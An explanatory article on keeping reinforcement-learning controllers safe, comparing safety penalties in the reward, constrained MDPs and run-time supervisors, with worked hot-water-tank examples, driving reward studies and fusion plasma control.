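# Safety in the reward or in a supervisor: two ways to keep reinforcement-learning controllers safe

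## Reward, constraint and supervisor: the basic choice

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many trials, a training algorithm adjusts the controller so that it collects more reward. Researchers have applied the method to robots, vehicles and energy systems, where a wrong action can break equipment or hurt someone. Designers want the controller to do its job efficiently and stay within safety limits. They can write the limits into the reward, so that the controller learns to respect them, or they can train for performance alone and add a supervisor, separate logic that checks each action and replaces the unsafe ones.

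Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, connect both options to a warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be sure of the purpose put into it. A designer can therefore get the purpose right or keep the means to interfere, and most work on safe reinforcement learning does one or the other.

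### What the controller maximises

For example, a controller might run the burner that heats a building's hot-water tank. The water must stay between 45 and 85 °C, and the fuel price changes over the day. Once an hour the controller observes the *state*, which is everything that affects what happens next, in this case the water temperature, the time and the fuel price. It then chooses an *action*, here a burner setting between off and full power. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network in modern systems. The *reward* for the hour is minus the cost of the fuel burned.

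This arrangement is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The state should therefore include the time, because less hot water will be drawn over the next few hours from a tank at 50 °C in the middle of the night than from one at 50 °C just before everyone showers.

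The controller's score over the long run is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

With hourly steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a euro of fuel burned 24 hours from now counts as about 79 cents. With γ = 0.9, it counts as 8 cents, and the controller hardly plans for tomorrow. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) express the discount factor as a time constant τ, with γ = e^(−1/τ). This gives a τ of about 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and between 9 and 10 steps for γ = 0.9. They add that a large enough delayed reward can still outweigh the discounting.

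Demand for hot water varies, so the same policy earns a different return on different days. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the *expected* return, the average over all the ways things could go. The *value function* gives this average for each starting state *s* under a policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid \text{start in } s \text{ and follow } \pi\,\right]$$

A policy with the highest average return can still risk a very bad outcome. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a small example with two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and the second 310 + 2γ, so ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first. But the first policy's worst outcome is 44 + 2γ, while the second never does worse than its average. Choosing the first policy therefore raises the expected return by 1 but risks a return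 266 below the second policy's minimum.

### States from which failure is certain

Safety in this literature usually means staying out of a *failure set*, the states that the system must never enter. For the tank, these are all temperatures below 45 °C or above 85 °C. Forbidding only the actions that immediately cause a failure is not enough, because some states outside the failure set lead to failure whatever the controller does.

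A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle stands 20 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car has not yet crashed or broken any limit, but no action can prevent a collision. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into the path of AI driving models, marks a sample as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² would prevent the collision. At a look-ahead time of half a second, 22% of the samples in one of its two data sets and 28% in the other were unavoidable. At longer look-ahead times, none were.

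The states from which some policy can avoid failure forever form the *viability kernel*. In the notation of Massiani and colleagues, with failure set $\mathcal{X}_F$ and $\phi_x^u(t)$ for the state that controller *u* reaches at time *t* after starting from *x*:

$$\mathcal{X}_V = \{x : \text{there is a } u \text{ with } \phi_x^u(t) \notin \mathcal{X}_F \text{ for all } t\}$$

A system can stay in the kernel indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within finite time. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) calls the same region the maximal safe set. Roboticists call states outside it "inevitable collision states", Fraichard and Asama's term, quoted in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020).

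Suppose that full burner power raises the tank's temperature by 6 °C an hour, and that the building's draw lowers it by 10 °C an hour between 6:00 and 8:00. Even at full power, the tank then cools by 8 °C over the two hours, so it has to be at 53 °C or more at 6:00. The table shows a tank that is at 50 °C at 5:00. The burner runs at full power from 6:00 in both cases, which differ only in what it does in the hour before.

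| Time | Burner off from 5:00 to 6:00 | Half power from 5:00 to 6:00 | Lower edge of the viability kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | 50 °C | 50 °C | 47 °C |
| 6:00 | 50 °C | 53 °C | 53 °C |
| 7:00 | 46 °C | 49 °C | 49 °C |
| 8:00 | 42 °C | 45 °C | 45 °C |

A step-by-step check allows the burner to stay off at 5:00, because the tank will still be at 50 °C an hour later. It finds no problem at 6:00 either. At 7:00, two hours after the mistake, it rejects every available action.

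Randomness complicates the definition. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the kernel for random systems as the states from which a policy can avoid failure with probability one. There might be no such states. If a rare surge in demand could empty the tank at any hour, for example, no temperature qualifies. Hsu and colleagues write that the designer can instead assume a bound on the disturbance and guarantee safety against everything within it, or accept a small stated probability of failure. They think the second option suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a car, because the rare events that a statistical assessment misses may be the ones that matter.

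A *safety margin* is a measured distance between the present state and a limit. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a version called margin to maneuver, the headroom left before the system violates a constraint. This margin is easy to measure but can mislead. For example, a tank at 50 °C at 6:00 has a margin of 5 °C to the limit, but it is already 3 °C below the edge of the kernel and bound to fail. The paper also describes *resilience* as the capacity to withstand a disturbance and then recover performance. A designer may want this from the tank as well as cheap operation and a wide margin.

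### Three designs for the heat store

The simplest design puts the limits in the reward. Each hour the controller receives minus the fuel cost, and a further penalty *p* if the temperature is out of range:

$$r_t = -\,\text{fuel cost}_t - p \cdot [\,T_t < 45 \text{ or } T_t > 85\,]$$

where the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Any standard training algorithm can work with this. The policy learns to heat the tank before the morning draw because its return falls if it does not, but how careful it becomes depends on *p*. Suppose that running close to the lower limit saves €3 of fuel a day and brings a one-in-a-hundred daily chance of a breach. At *p* = 200 the expected penalty is €2 a day, and the policy with the highest expected return takes the gamble. At *p* = 400 it does not. (Massiani and colleagues proved that in systems without randomness, and under mild assumptions,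 some finite penalty is always enough.)

The penalty can also have a physical meaning. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for the Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024), which deals with an industrial heat store, penalizes the policy if the store ends the period below a critical temperature. The penalty is the cost, at a preset price, of the grid electricity needed to bring the temperature back up as fast as possible. If the store ends above the critical temperature, the policy receives a credit for the energy saved.

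In the second design the reward contains only the fuel cost, and a separate cost signal counts the hours out of range. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return *J* among those whose expected total cost *J<sub>c</sub>* stays within a limit *d*:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

This is a constrained MDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the prevalent formalism of recent years. The designer sets a limit in meaningful units instead of guessing a penalty, and the algorithm finds the weight on the cost that makes the policy respect that limit. But the limit applies to an average, so a limit of 0.1 cold hours per day permits one cold hour every ten days, ignoring discounting. As Kushwaha and colleagues note, a limit that must hold at every step is stricter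 and hard to handle through learning, and designers often use an external mechanism to enforce it.

That mechanism is the third design, in which the policy learns to save fuel and a supervisor takes over near the limit. Ruelens, Claessens and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater*, built almost exactly this for a domestic heater. Their policy switched the heating element on or off based on the day, the quarter-hour and readings from eight temperature sensors. A backup controller overruled it, applying full power when the stored heat fell to a lower bound and cutting power when it reached an upper one. Over 40 days in the laboratory, with a simulated household drawing 120 litres a day, electricity cost 15% less than under an ordinary thermostat. Excluding the first ten days, when the policy was still experimenting, the saving was 28%. The thermostat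 took no account of prices, so these figures measure the savings from heating when power is cheap, but they also show that a policy can achieve those savings with a backup controller in place.

When a supervisor steps in affects both safety and how freely the policy can act. For the tank with the morning draw, a supervisor that fires the burner at 45 °C or 47 °C acts too late. A fixed threshold of 53 °C, monitored continuously, is safe at every hour, but it stops the policy from letting the tank cool overnight while fuel is expensive. Hsu and colleagues define an ideal case, the least restrictive safety filter, which overrides an action only if that action would immediately take the system out of the maximal safe set. At 5:00 and 50 °C, such a filter would allow any burner setting of at least half power and block the rest. This requires knowing where the edge of the maximal safe set lies,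 which is hard to work out for most real systems.

### Inside or outside the objective, computed or written by hand

Where a design puts safety and how its safety logic is produced are independent questions, though discussions often conflate them. Safety can sit in the objective that the policy maximises or outside it. In either case, the safety logic can come from an optimisation or be written by an engineer, so what is in the reward is not necessarily learned and optimised, and a supervisor is not necessarily a list of rules.

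The water heater's backup controller is a hand-written rule of three lines. The home energy system in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024), which charges a house battery and an electric car, instead uses a supervisor that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Among the charging powers that respect the limits of the grid connection and the devices, the supervisor computes the one closest to the policy's proposal. A preset rule takes over only if the proposal is very far from all permissible values. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, describe this kind of minimal correction as a dominant template in their part of the field. The optimisation minimises the change to the policy's action and does not take the energy bill into account.

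Designers often choose the safety penalty in a reward by hand, for example setting it at 200. A constrained MDP uses a computed weight instead, but it also places safety in the reward, because its limit acts only through training, even though it looks like an external rule. After training, the policy keeps what it learned under the limit, but nothing checks its actions.

Some objections apply to a particular implementation rather than to the choice between reward and supervisor. One is that a crude rule, such as a fixed threshold of 53 °C, wastes the tank's flexibility, but a supervisor that used a better calculation would avoid this problem. Likewise, the objection that nobody knows how large *p* should be is not an argument against putting safety in the objective in general.

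### How surveys divide the field

García and Fernández, the usual reference for this division, sorted the work up to 2015 into two groups. Methods in the first group change the optimality criterion to the worst-case return, a mixture of return and risk, the return under constraints, or a measure borrowed from finance. Methods in the second group keep the criterion and change exploration, which is how the learner tries out actions. They give the learner prior knowledge, demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or they use a measure of risk to guide exploration. The teacher may be a person or a simple controller, and in some of these methods it supplies actions whenever it detects a need, which is close to what a supervisor does.

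The two groups correspond only roughly to reward and supervisor. García and Fernández note that the second group includes the first, since a learner with a different criterion will also explore differently. Moreover, exploration is part of training, whereas a supervisor may keep working for as long as the plant runs. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) still uses the split and classes shielding, the replacement of unsafe actions, under exploration.

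Other recent surveys classify methods by where safety enters, which is closer to the three designs for the tank. Kushwaha and Biron distinguish a soft signal in the reward, a hard filter at execution time and a constraint inside policy optimisation. In their account, the soft signal is the easiest to add but still allows violations, especially early in training or when conditions change. The filter enforces its limits as long as a permissible action exists, but it needs a model of the system. The constraint often holds only on average. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) lists the same three for particle accelerators, with constrained MDPs as an option "in principle". In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for combining training that teaches a system to follow instructions, checks on whether each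 proposed action is physically safe, and run-time and hardware safeguards that can block a command.

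## Writing efficiency, safety margins and resilience into a reward

Brandner and Lucia (2025) note in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning* that chemical process controllers trained by reinforcement learning mostly handle even hard constraints as penalty terms in the reward. The designer has to turn each aim into a number and decide how to weight these numbers against each other.

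### A term for each aim

Efficiency is the simplest aim to express because it can usually be measured in money. For a simulated nuclear plant, Dave, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Performance Optimization*, combined revenue for meeting power demand with penalties for violating constraints, which they equated with wear and tear. Wear that isn't reflected in the energy bill needs its own term, because training otherwise does nothing to discourage it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a controller that held a plasma in a fusion device but strained the machine's auxiliary coils, so the team had to remove those coils from its control and retrain it.

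A reward can include a safety margin as a penalty that grows as the system approaches a limit. For the hot-water tank, which must stay between 45 and 85 °C, the margin *m* is the difference between the tank's temperature and the nearer limit. A designer might set the penalty to zero when *m* is at least 5 °C and make it proportional to (1 − *m*/5)² when *m* is smaller. This factor is 0.04 at 49 °C, 0.64 at 46 °C and 1 at the limit.

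A reward can penalize failure by subtracting a fixed amount or by ending the episode, which is one training run. In the simulated fusion device of *Praxist* (2026), the episode ends at once if the plasma drifts out of position, loses its current or touches the wall, or if a coil exceeds its limit. Ending early is a punishment only if the controller would have earned positive rewards by continuing. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a plasma controller up to 1 point for each of 400 steps and −1 for a failed step. With rewards like these, if a failure ended the run early, the controller would usually lose more from the missed steps than from the −1.

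The tank's rewards are all costs, which reverses the effect. Suppose the tank burns €20 of fuel a day, or about 83 cents an hour. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per hour, the discounted cost of all future fuel is about €83. If failure ended the episode and cost only €50, the best policy would be to turn the burner off and let the tank go cold. The designer can avoid this by continuing the episode after a failure, so that fuel costs still accrue.

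Resilience is harder to reduce to one number. *ARM-IRL* (Sahu, Venkataramanan and Macwan, 2025) mentions a measure for power grids that records how fast and how far performance drops, how degraded the system is after the drop, and how soon it recovers. A simpler measure adds up the lost performance from the start of a disturbance until full recovery. Suppose the building's target water temperature is 55 °C, and the burner fails from 6:00 to 7:00, during the morning draw. A tank that starts at 60 °C is at 50 °C at 7:00, 46 °C at 8:00 and 52 °C at 9:00, a total shortfall of 5 + 9 + 3 = 17 degree-hours. A tank that starts at 65 °C falls short only at 8:00, by 4 degree-hours. Both tanks stay above the 45 °C limit. A tank that starts at 53 °C, which is just warm enough if the burner works, would fall below the limit, to 43 °C, by 7:00.

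This term has no effect unless disturbances occur in training. Sahu and colleagues therefore start each training run of their grid controller with a randomly chosen load profile and one to three failed power lines.

The full reward for the tank is then:

$$r_t = -f_t - w_b\,|b_t - b_{t-1}| - w_m \max\left(0,\ 1 - \tfrac{m_t}{5}\right)^2 - w_d\, D_t \max(0,\ 55 - T_t) - p\,F_t$$

Here *f* is the fuel cost in euros, *b* the burner setting from 0 to 1, *m* the margin and *T* the temperature. *D* is 1 from the start of a fault until the tank is back at 55 °C, and *F* is 1 in the hour when the temperature leaves the permitted range. Both are otherwise 0. The state must now include the previous burner setting and whether the tank is still recovering, because the reward depends on them.

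| Aim | Example weight | What the weight means |
|---|---|---|
| Less burner wear | *w<sub>b</sub>* = €0.20 | Switching from off to full power has to save at least 20 cents |
| Wider margin | *w<sub>m</sub>* = €0.50 | An hour at 46 °C costs 32 cents |
| Resilience | *w<sub>d</sub>* = €0.30 | The burner fault costs €5.10 from 60 °C and €1.20 from 65 °C |
| No failure | *p* = €1,000 | Leaving the range once costs as much as 50 days of fuel |

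### Weights as exchange rates

Each weight sets a price at which the policy trades one aim for another. Suppose that running closer to the lower limit saves €5 a day and that a failure costs €1,000. If the cautious alternative never fails, the risky policy has the higher expected return as long as its daily chance of failure is below

$$q^* = \frac{\text{daily saving}}{\text{cost of a failure}} = \frac{5}{1000} = 0.5\%$$

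A policy that fails once every 200 days on average therefore breaks even. If the designer wants no more than one failure in ten years, the penalty must be at least 5 × 3,650 = €18,250.

The frequency of disturbances in training works like another weight. In the burner fault above, starting 5 °C warmer saves €3.90. If the fault occurs on one training morning in a hundred, the extra heat is worth 3.9 cents a morning, and the policy will add it only if it costs no more than that. If the fault occurs on one morning in ten, the extra heat is worth 39 cents. Adding many faults to training to teach the policy to handle them therefore also increases how much it will spend on protection.

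The horizon, which is how far ahead rewards still count significantly toward the return, also changes the exchange rate, even if the penalty stays the same. Suppose the policy saves the €5 now and the possible failure comes 24 hours later. With γ = 0.99, the €1,000 penalty counts as €786 and the acceptable risk rises to 0.64%. With γ = 0.9, it counts as €80 and the acceptable risk is 6.3%, more than twelve times the figure without discounting.

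### What published driving rewards allowed

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of check to rewards that researchers had used to train driving policies. They compared a trip in which the car stays parked, one in which it reaches its destination, and one in which it crashes halfway. Nine reward functions, published between 2017 and 2020, were described in enough detail for the comparison, and seven of them scored the crash higher than staying parked.

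They also calculated how many crashes each reward would tolerate. If *G* is the undiscounted return of a trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when the probability *p* of arriving safely satisfies:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a 10 km trip scores 100 points if the car arrives, 0 if it stays parked and −400 if it crashes. The break-even value of *p* is then 0.8, or four safe trips for every crash. Including the half-trip before the crash, the car travels 45 km per collision. A break-even point of a million kilometres per collision would require a crash score of about −10 million.

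Knox and colleagues estimate that even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.

Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties small. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a large penalty it may learn to stay parked instead of learning to drive. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as driving improves. Eight of the research groups told them how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way reflect what helped a particular algorithm learn, and may not match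 anyone's view of acceptable risk.

One remedy they suggest is to express everything in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, a policy would risk a death to save $5 only if the chance was below about one in 2.3 million. Some things are still hard to price, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, found that designers still gave the reward too little attention.

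### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers, 13 of which used rewards for ways of driving as well as for outcomes, such as rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. This practice, called *reward shaping*, gives the learner feedback long before it arrives or crashes, but it can also change which policy is best. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

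The tank's margin term has the same problem. It penalizes water at 47 °C, which is a warning sign but harms nobody, so the policy burns extra fuel to avoid it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. When the system moves from *s* to *s′*, the learner receives an additional reward:

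$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, each state's potential is added once on arrival and subtracted once on departure, with the same discount. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

This holds if the potential is bounded and, where episodes can end, is zero in the final state. Every policy's return from a given starting state then changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

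For the tank, the potential could be €1 for each degree above 45 °C. A policy that heats the water from 50 to 53 °C between 5:00 and 6:00 immediately receives 0.99 × 8 − 5 = €2.92. If it leaves the burner off, it loses 5 cents. Without shaping, it would get no signal that this was a mistake until the tank went cold two or three hours later. The policy loses the heating bonus again when the morning draw cools the tank from 53 to 49 °C, which subtracts €4.04. If the designer rewarded heating but did not penalize cooling, a policy could increase its reward by repeatedly heating the tank and letting it cool. Knox and colleagues describe the driving version of this loophole, in which a car circles to collect the reward for progress and never arrives.

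Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other form of shaping can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the system. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed why the method affects only learning. A learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential as its first estimate of the return.

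The tank's designer therefore has to choose the margin term according to its purpose. If the aim is to speed up learning, the term should take the potential-based form. Providing a buffer against model errors or faults left out of training requires a term that changes the best policy, and maintaining that buffer uses extra fuel. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, so a short training run can still end with a different policy depending on the shaping.

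### Deriving the reward from a model, a formula or an expert

Some researchers have tried to replace hand-picked terms with ones that follow from something else the designer knows. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from an approximate linear model of the system. Their method, Phy-DRL, adds a learned correction to the action of a fixed linear controller. A solver uses the model to compute both this controller and a *safety envelope*, an ellipsoid that lies inside the permitted states. The number

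$$V(s) = s^{\top} P s$$

measures how far the state is from the centre of the envelope. It is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge. If temperature were the only variable, an envelope from 45 to 85 °C would have V = ((T − 65)/20)². Control engineers call such a measure a Lyapunov function if it keeps falling as the controller runs.

At each step, the reward compares where the model predicts the fixed controller alone would take the system, $\hat{s}_{k+1}$, with where the system actually goes:

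$$r_k = V(\hat{s}_{k+1}) - V(s_{k+1})$$

A second term rewards performance, such as low energy use. The solver chooses the fixed controller so that, in the model, *V* shrinks at every step to at most α times its previous value, for some α between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues proved that the system never leaves the envelope if it starts inside and *r* is at least α − 1 at every step. The argument takes one line:

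$$V(s_{k+1}) = V(\hat{s}_{k+1}) - r_k \le \alpha V(s_k) + 1 - \alpha \le 1$$

With α = 0.9, for example, *r* must never fall below −0.1. The reward uses the actual next state, so the proof holds even though the linear model is imperfect. But training maximises an expected sum, so good steps or saved energy can offset a bad step. A high return alone therefore does not show that the trained policy meets the theorem's condition, and the designer has to check this separately. Cao and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a four-legged robot, where it learned quickly and with a smaller network.

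A designer can also write the requirement as a logical formula and let software produce the reward. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, use linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always" (□), "eventually" (◇), "next" and "until". For the tank, one could write:

$$\Box\,(45 \le T \le 85)\ \wedge\ \Box\Diamond\,(T \ge 65)$$

This means that the temperature always stays in range and that it reaches 65 °C again and again, perhaps to kill bacteria. The software converts the formula into an automaton, which tracks progress. Here it records whether the tank is waiting to reach 65 °C, has just reached it, or has left the permitted range, after which nothing can satisfy the formula. The learner's state combines the tank's state with the automaton's. The learner receives a positive reward when the automaton reaches a state that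 counts as progress, and zero otherwise. If the formula contains several recurring tasks, the learner must complete the others before it is rewarded for the same one again.

Hasanbeig and colleagues designed this reward so that the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The designer therefore does not need to choose a failure penalty. But the reward ignores efficiency, so a policy that succeeds with a probability of 99.9% ranks above one at 99.8%, however much more fuel it uses. If the designer adds fuel use to the reward, they must again choose how much weight to give it relative to satisfying the formula. Because the formula describes what the finished policy should do, the researchers use a separate mechanism, called safe padding, to keep the learner away from risky actions during training.

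For resilience, even stating the requirement can be difficult. A grid operator may know which customers to reconnect first without being able to give the weights behind the decision. Sahu and colleagues use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's actions. In its simplest form, the reward that they want to learn is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the time *t* and the state *s*:

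$$R(t,s) = \sum_i w_i(t,s)\,R_i(t,s)$$

The relative weight of response time and cost, for example, can then differ between a quiet day and a major outage. They also wrote a conventional reward for the same task, which treats all critical loads as equally urgent. It gives 20 points when all critical loads have power again and otherwise subtracts one point for each one still without power.

They tested the approach in simulation on a standard model of a distribution grid with 123 connection points (buses). The controller could operate eight switches to restore power after line failures, and in some tests it also had to reroute data around routers under attack. One neural network learned to imitate the expert, while a second learned to tell the two apart and supplied the reward. On the combined task, the resulting policy needed fewer steps than the expert to restore all critical loads. The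 journal version of *ARM-IRL* reports faster restoration than with conventional reinforcement learning. These results measure the speed of recovery but not how much supply customers lose in the meantime.

The "expert" was a set of heuristic algorithms, because the researchers had no real operators to learn from. The learned reward therefore reflects the priorities of those algorithms. Even with a human expert, many different rewards would explain the same actions. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one, and that trusting it blindly is unacceptable where safety matters. Comparing trips, as they do, can still expose some errors, because the method works on any reward, learned or written by hand.

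### A reward for fusion plasma

In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a controller with a reward that had only two parts and ran it on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, a ring-shaped device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Higher plasma pressure produces more fusion power, but it can also trigger a *tearing instability*, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect. This often leads to a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage a large reactor.

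The researchers had trained a neural network on past experiments to predict the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. With β<sub>N</sub> for the predicted pressure (in normalised units), *h* for the predicted likelihood of tearing, between 0 and 1, and *k* for a threshold that the designer chooses, the reward is:

$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } h < k \\ k - h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

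Below the threshold, the reward increases with pressure. Above it, the reward no longer depends on pressure and falls as tearing becomes more likely, so the policy learns which direction is safer. With *k* = 0.5 and a pressure of 2, the reward drops from 2 to about 0 at the threshold, and reaches −0.5 when the model predicts tearing with certainty. Most of the penalty therefore comes from losing the reward for pressure.

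The same exchange-rate calculation applies. Suppose a pressure of 2.0 never takes the plasma over the threshold, while 2.3 sometimes takes it just over. The higher pressure gives a better average reward only if the plasma crosses the threshold in fewer than 13% of steps (0.3/2.3). The designer can set the level of caution more directly by changing the threshold, but the threshold limits a predicted likelihood, and the prediction can be wrong. For example, a 10% error in the measured electron density changed the prediction by about 20% on average.

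During training, the policy received plasma measurements drawn at random from past experiments and chose the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. The neural network predicted the result, and the formula scored it. On DIII-D, the researchers first ran a conventional controller at a pressure of 2.3. A large instability appeared after 2.6 seconds, and the plasma disrupted at 3.1 seconds. At a pressure of 1.7, the conventional controller kept the plasma stable. The learned controller with *k* = 0.5 also kept it stable until the planned end of the run, and achieved a higher pressure over time than the conventional controller did at 1.7.

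With *k* = 0.7, the controller pushed the pressure harder early on, and the predicted likelihood of tearing then stayed at around 0.7, but the plasma survived. With *k* = 0.2, the most cautious setting, the plasma disrupted. The prediction model could have forecast the instability 300 milliseconds ahead, and the controller tried to lower the beam power. But the beams were already at the minimum power set by a separate rule, which was meant to keep the plasma from dropping into a less efficient mode. Seo and colleagues had not included that rule in training, so the policy had never learned to allow for it.

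In that session, all but one of the runs without the learned controller disrupted. Only two of the runs with it did, the one with *k* = 0.2 and one in which the machine lost control of the plasma current for an unrelated reason. The runs were few and their settings varied, and the researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

Later work at DIII-D still predicts tearing but does not always use a reward. The controller in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model to predict tearing and a hand-written rule to respond. When the predicted probability passes 10%, the rule aims one microwave source at the region where tearing starts, and at 20% it aims a second one there. The alternative, driving current there continuously, takes more heating power than necessary, according to *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through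 machine learning on DIII-D*. In a 2026 talk, *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein reported reliable predictions more than 500 milliseconds before tearing begins.

Reward-trained controllers are still used for other plasma tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work from the same year on controlling the plasma's magnetic configuration at DIII-D and at the EAST tokamak in China. The 2025 system at DIII-D also runs a policy trained to follow a pressure target, which sets the heating power directly. Its commands are still limited to a fixed range before they reach the machine.

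## When a failure penalty makes the best policy safe, and when none can

With a failure penalty of €1,000, the best policy will include a 0.5% chance of failure if that saves more than €5. Raising the penalty shrinks the acceptable chance but never brings it to zero. In a system without randomness, however, a sequence of actions either leads to failure or does not, so small chances do not arise. For such systems, Massiani and colleagues worked out how large the penalty must be for every optimal policy to be safe.

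### A sufficient penalty in a system without randomness

The proof rests on three assumptions. The present state and action fully determine the next state, rewards have an upper and a lower limit, and a system that has left the viability kernel fails within at most *T* steps, whatever the controller does. On failure the controller pays the penalty *p* once and the run ends. Above a threshold *p*\*, the policies with the highest return are then the ones that never fail from any state in the kernel and that do best at the task among all policies that never fail. There is no upper limit, so a penalty of ten times the threshold has the same best policies as one just above it. The threshold is:

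$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

- *R*<sub>out</sub> is the highest reward for one step outside the kernel. The fraction after it adds up such rewards, with discounting, until the system fails.
- *R*<sub>leave</sub> is the highest reward for an action after which the system is outside the kernel, and *R*<sub>stay</sub> the lowest for an action after which it is inside.
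- *V*<sub>min</sub> is the return of the best never-failing policy from the least favourable state in the kernel.
- Dividing by γ<sup>T</sup> makes up for the discounting of a penalty that may arrive *T* steps late.

The formula comes from comparing two actions inside the kernel. One that leaves it earns at most *R*<sub>leave</sub> now, then at most the rewards available before failure, minus the discounted penalty. One that stays earns at least *R*<sub>stay</sub> now and *V*<sub>min</sub> from the next step on. Staying is better if:

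$$R_{\text{leave}} + \gamma\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^{T} p\right] < R_{\text{stay}} + \gamma V_{\min}$$

Solving for *p* gives the threshold. The penalty appears only on the left, because a policy that never fails never incurs it. When the penalty is above the threshold, an optimal policy therefore never leaves the kernel. Such a policy incurs no penalty, so its return equals its task score, and it must be the safe policy with the highest task score.

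Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the lowest safe value is 0 and failure comes within 10 steps:

| Discount factor γ | Sum in the square brackets | What one point of penalty counts for after 10 steps | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.5 | 0.90 | 12.7 |
| 0.9 | 8.0 | 0.35 | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 4,095 |

The short-sighted controller has less to gain from leaving the kernel, but it barely registers a penalty ten steps away.

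Looking further ahead can also raise the threshold if staying safe reduces the reward. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot on a shelf that loses one point per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives over the near edge instead, it gains one point per unit of time while it falls, and then breaks. Suppose it needs five units of time to cross the shelf and one to fall. By their formula for this case, the smallest penalty that keeps it on the shelf is about 59 if the time constant τ is 0.2, 4.4 if τ is 1, and 5.4 if τ is 10. The penalty rises again at τ = 10 because the robot looks further ahead and gives more weight to the points it loses while crossing.

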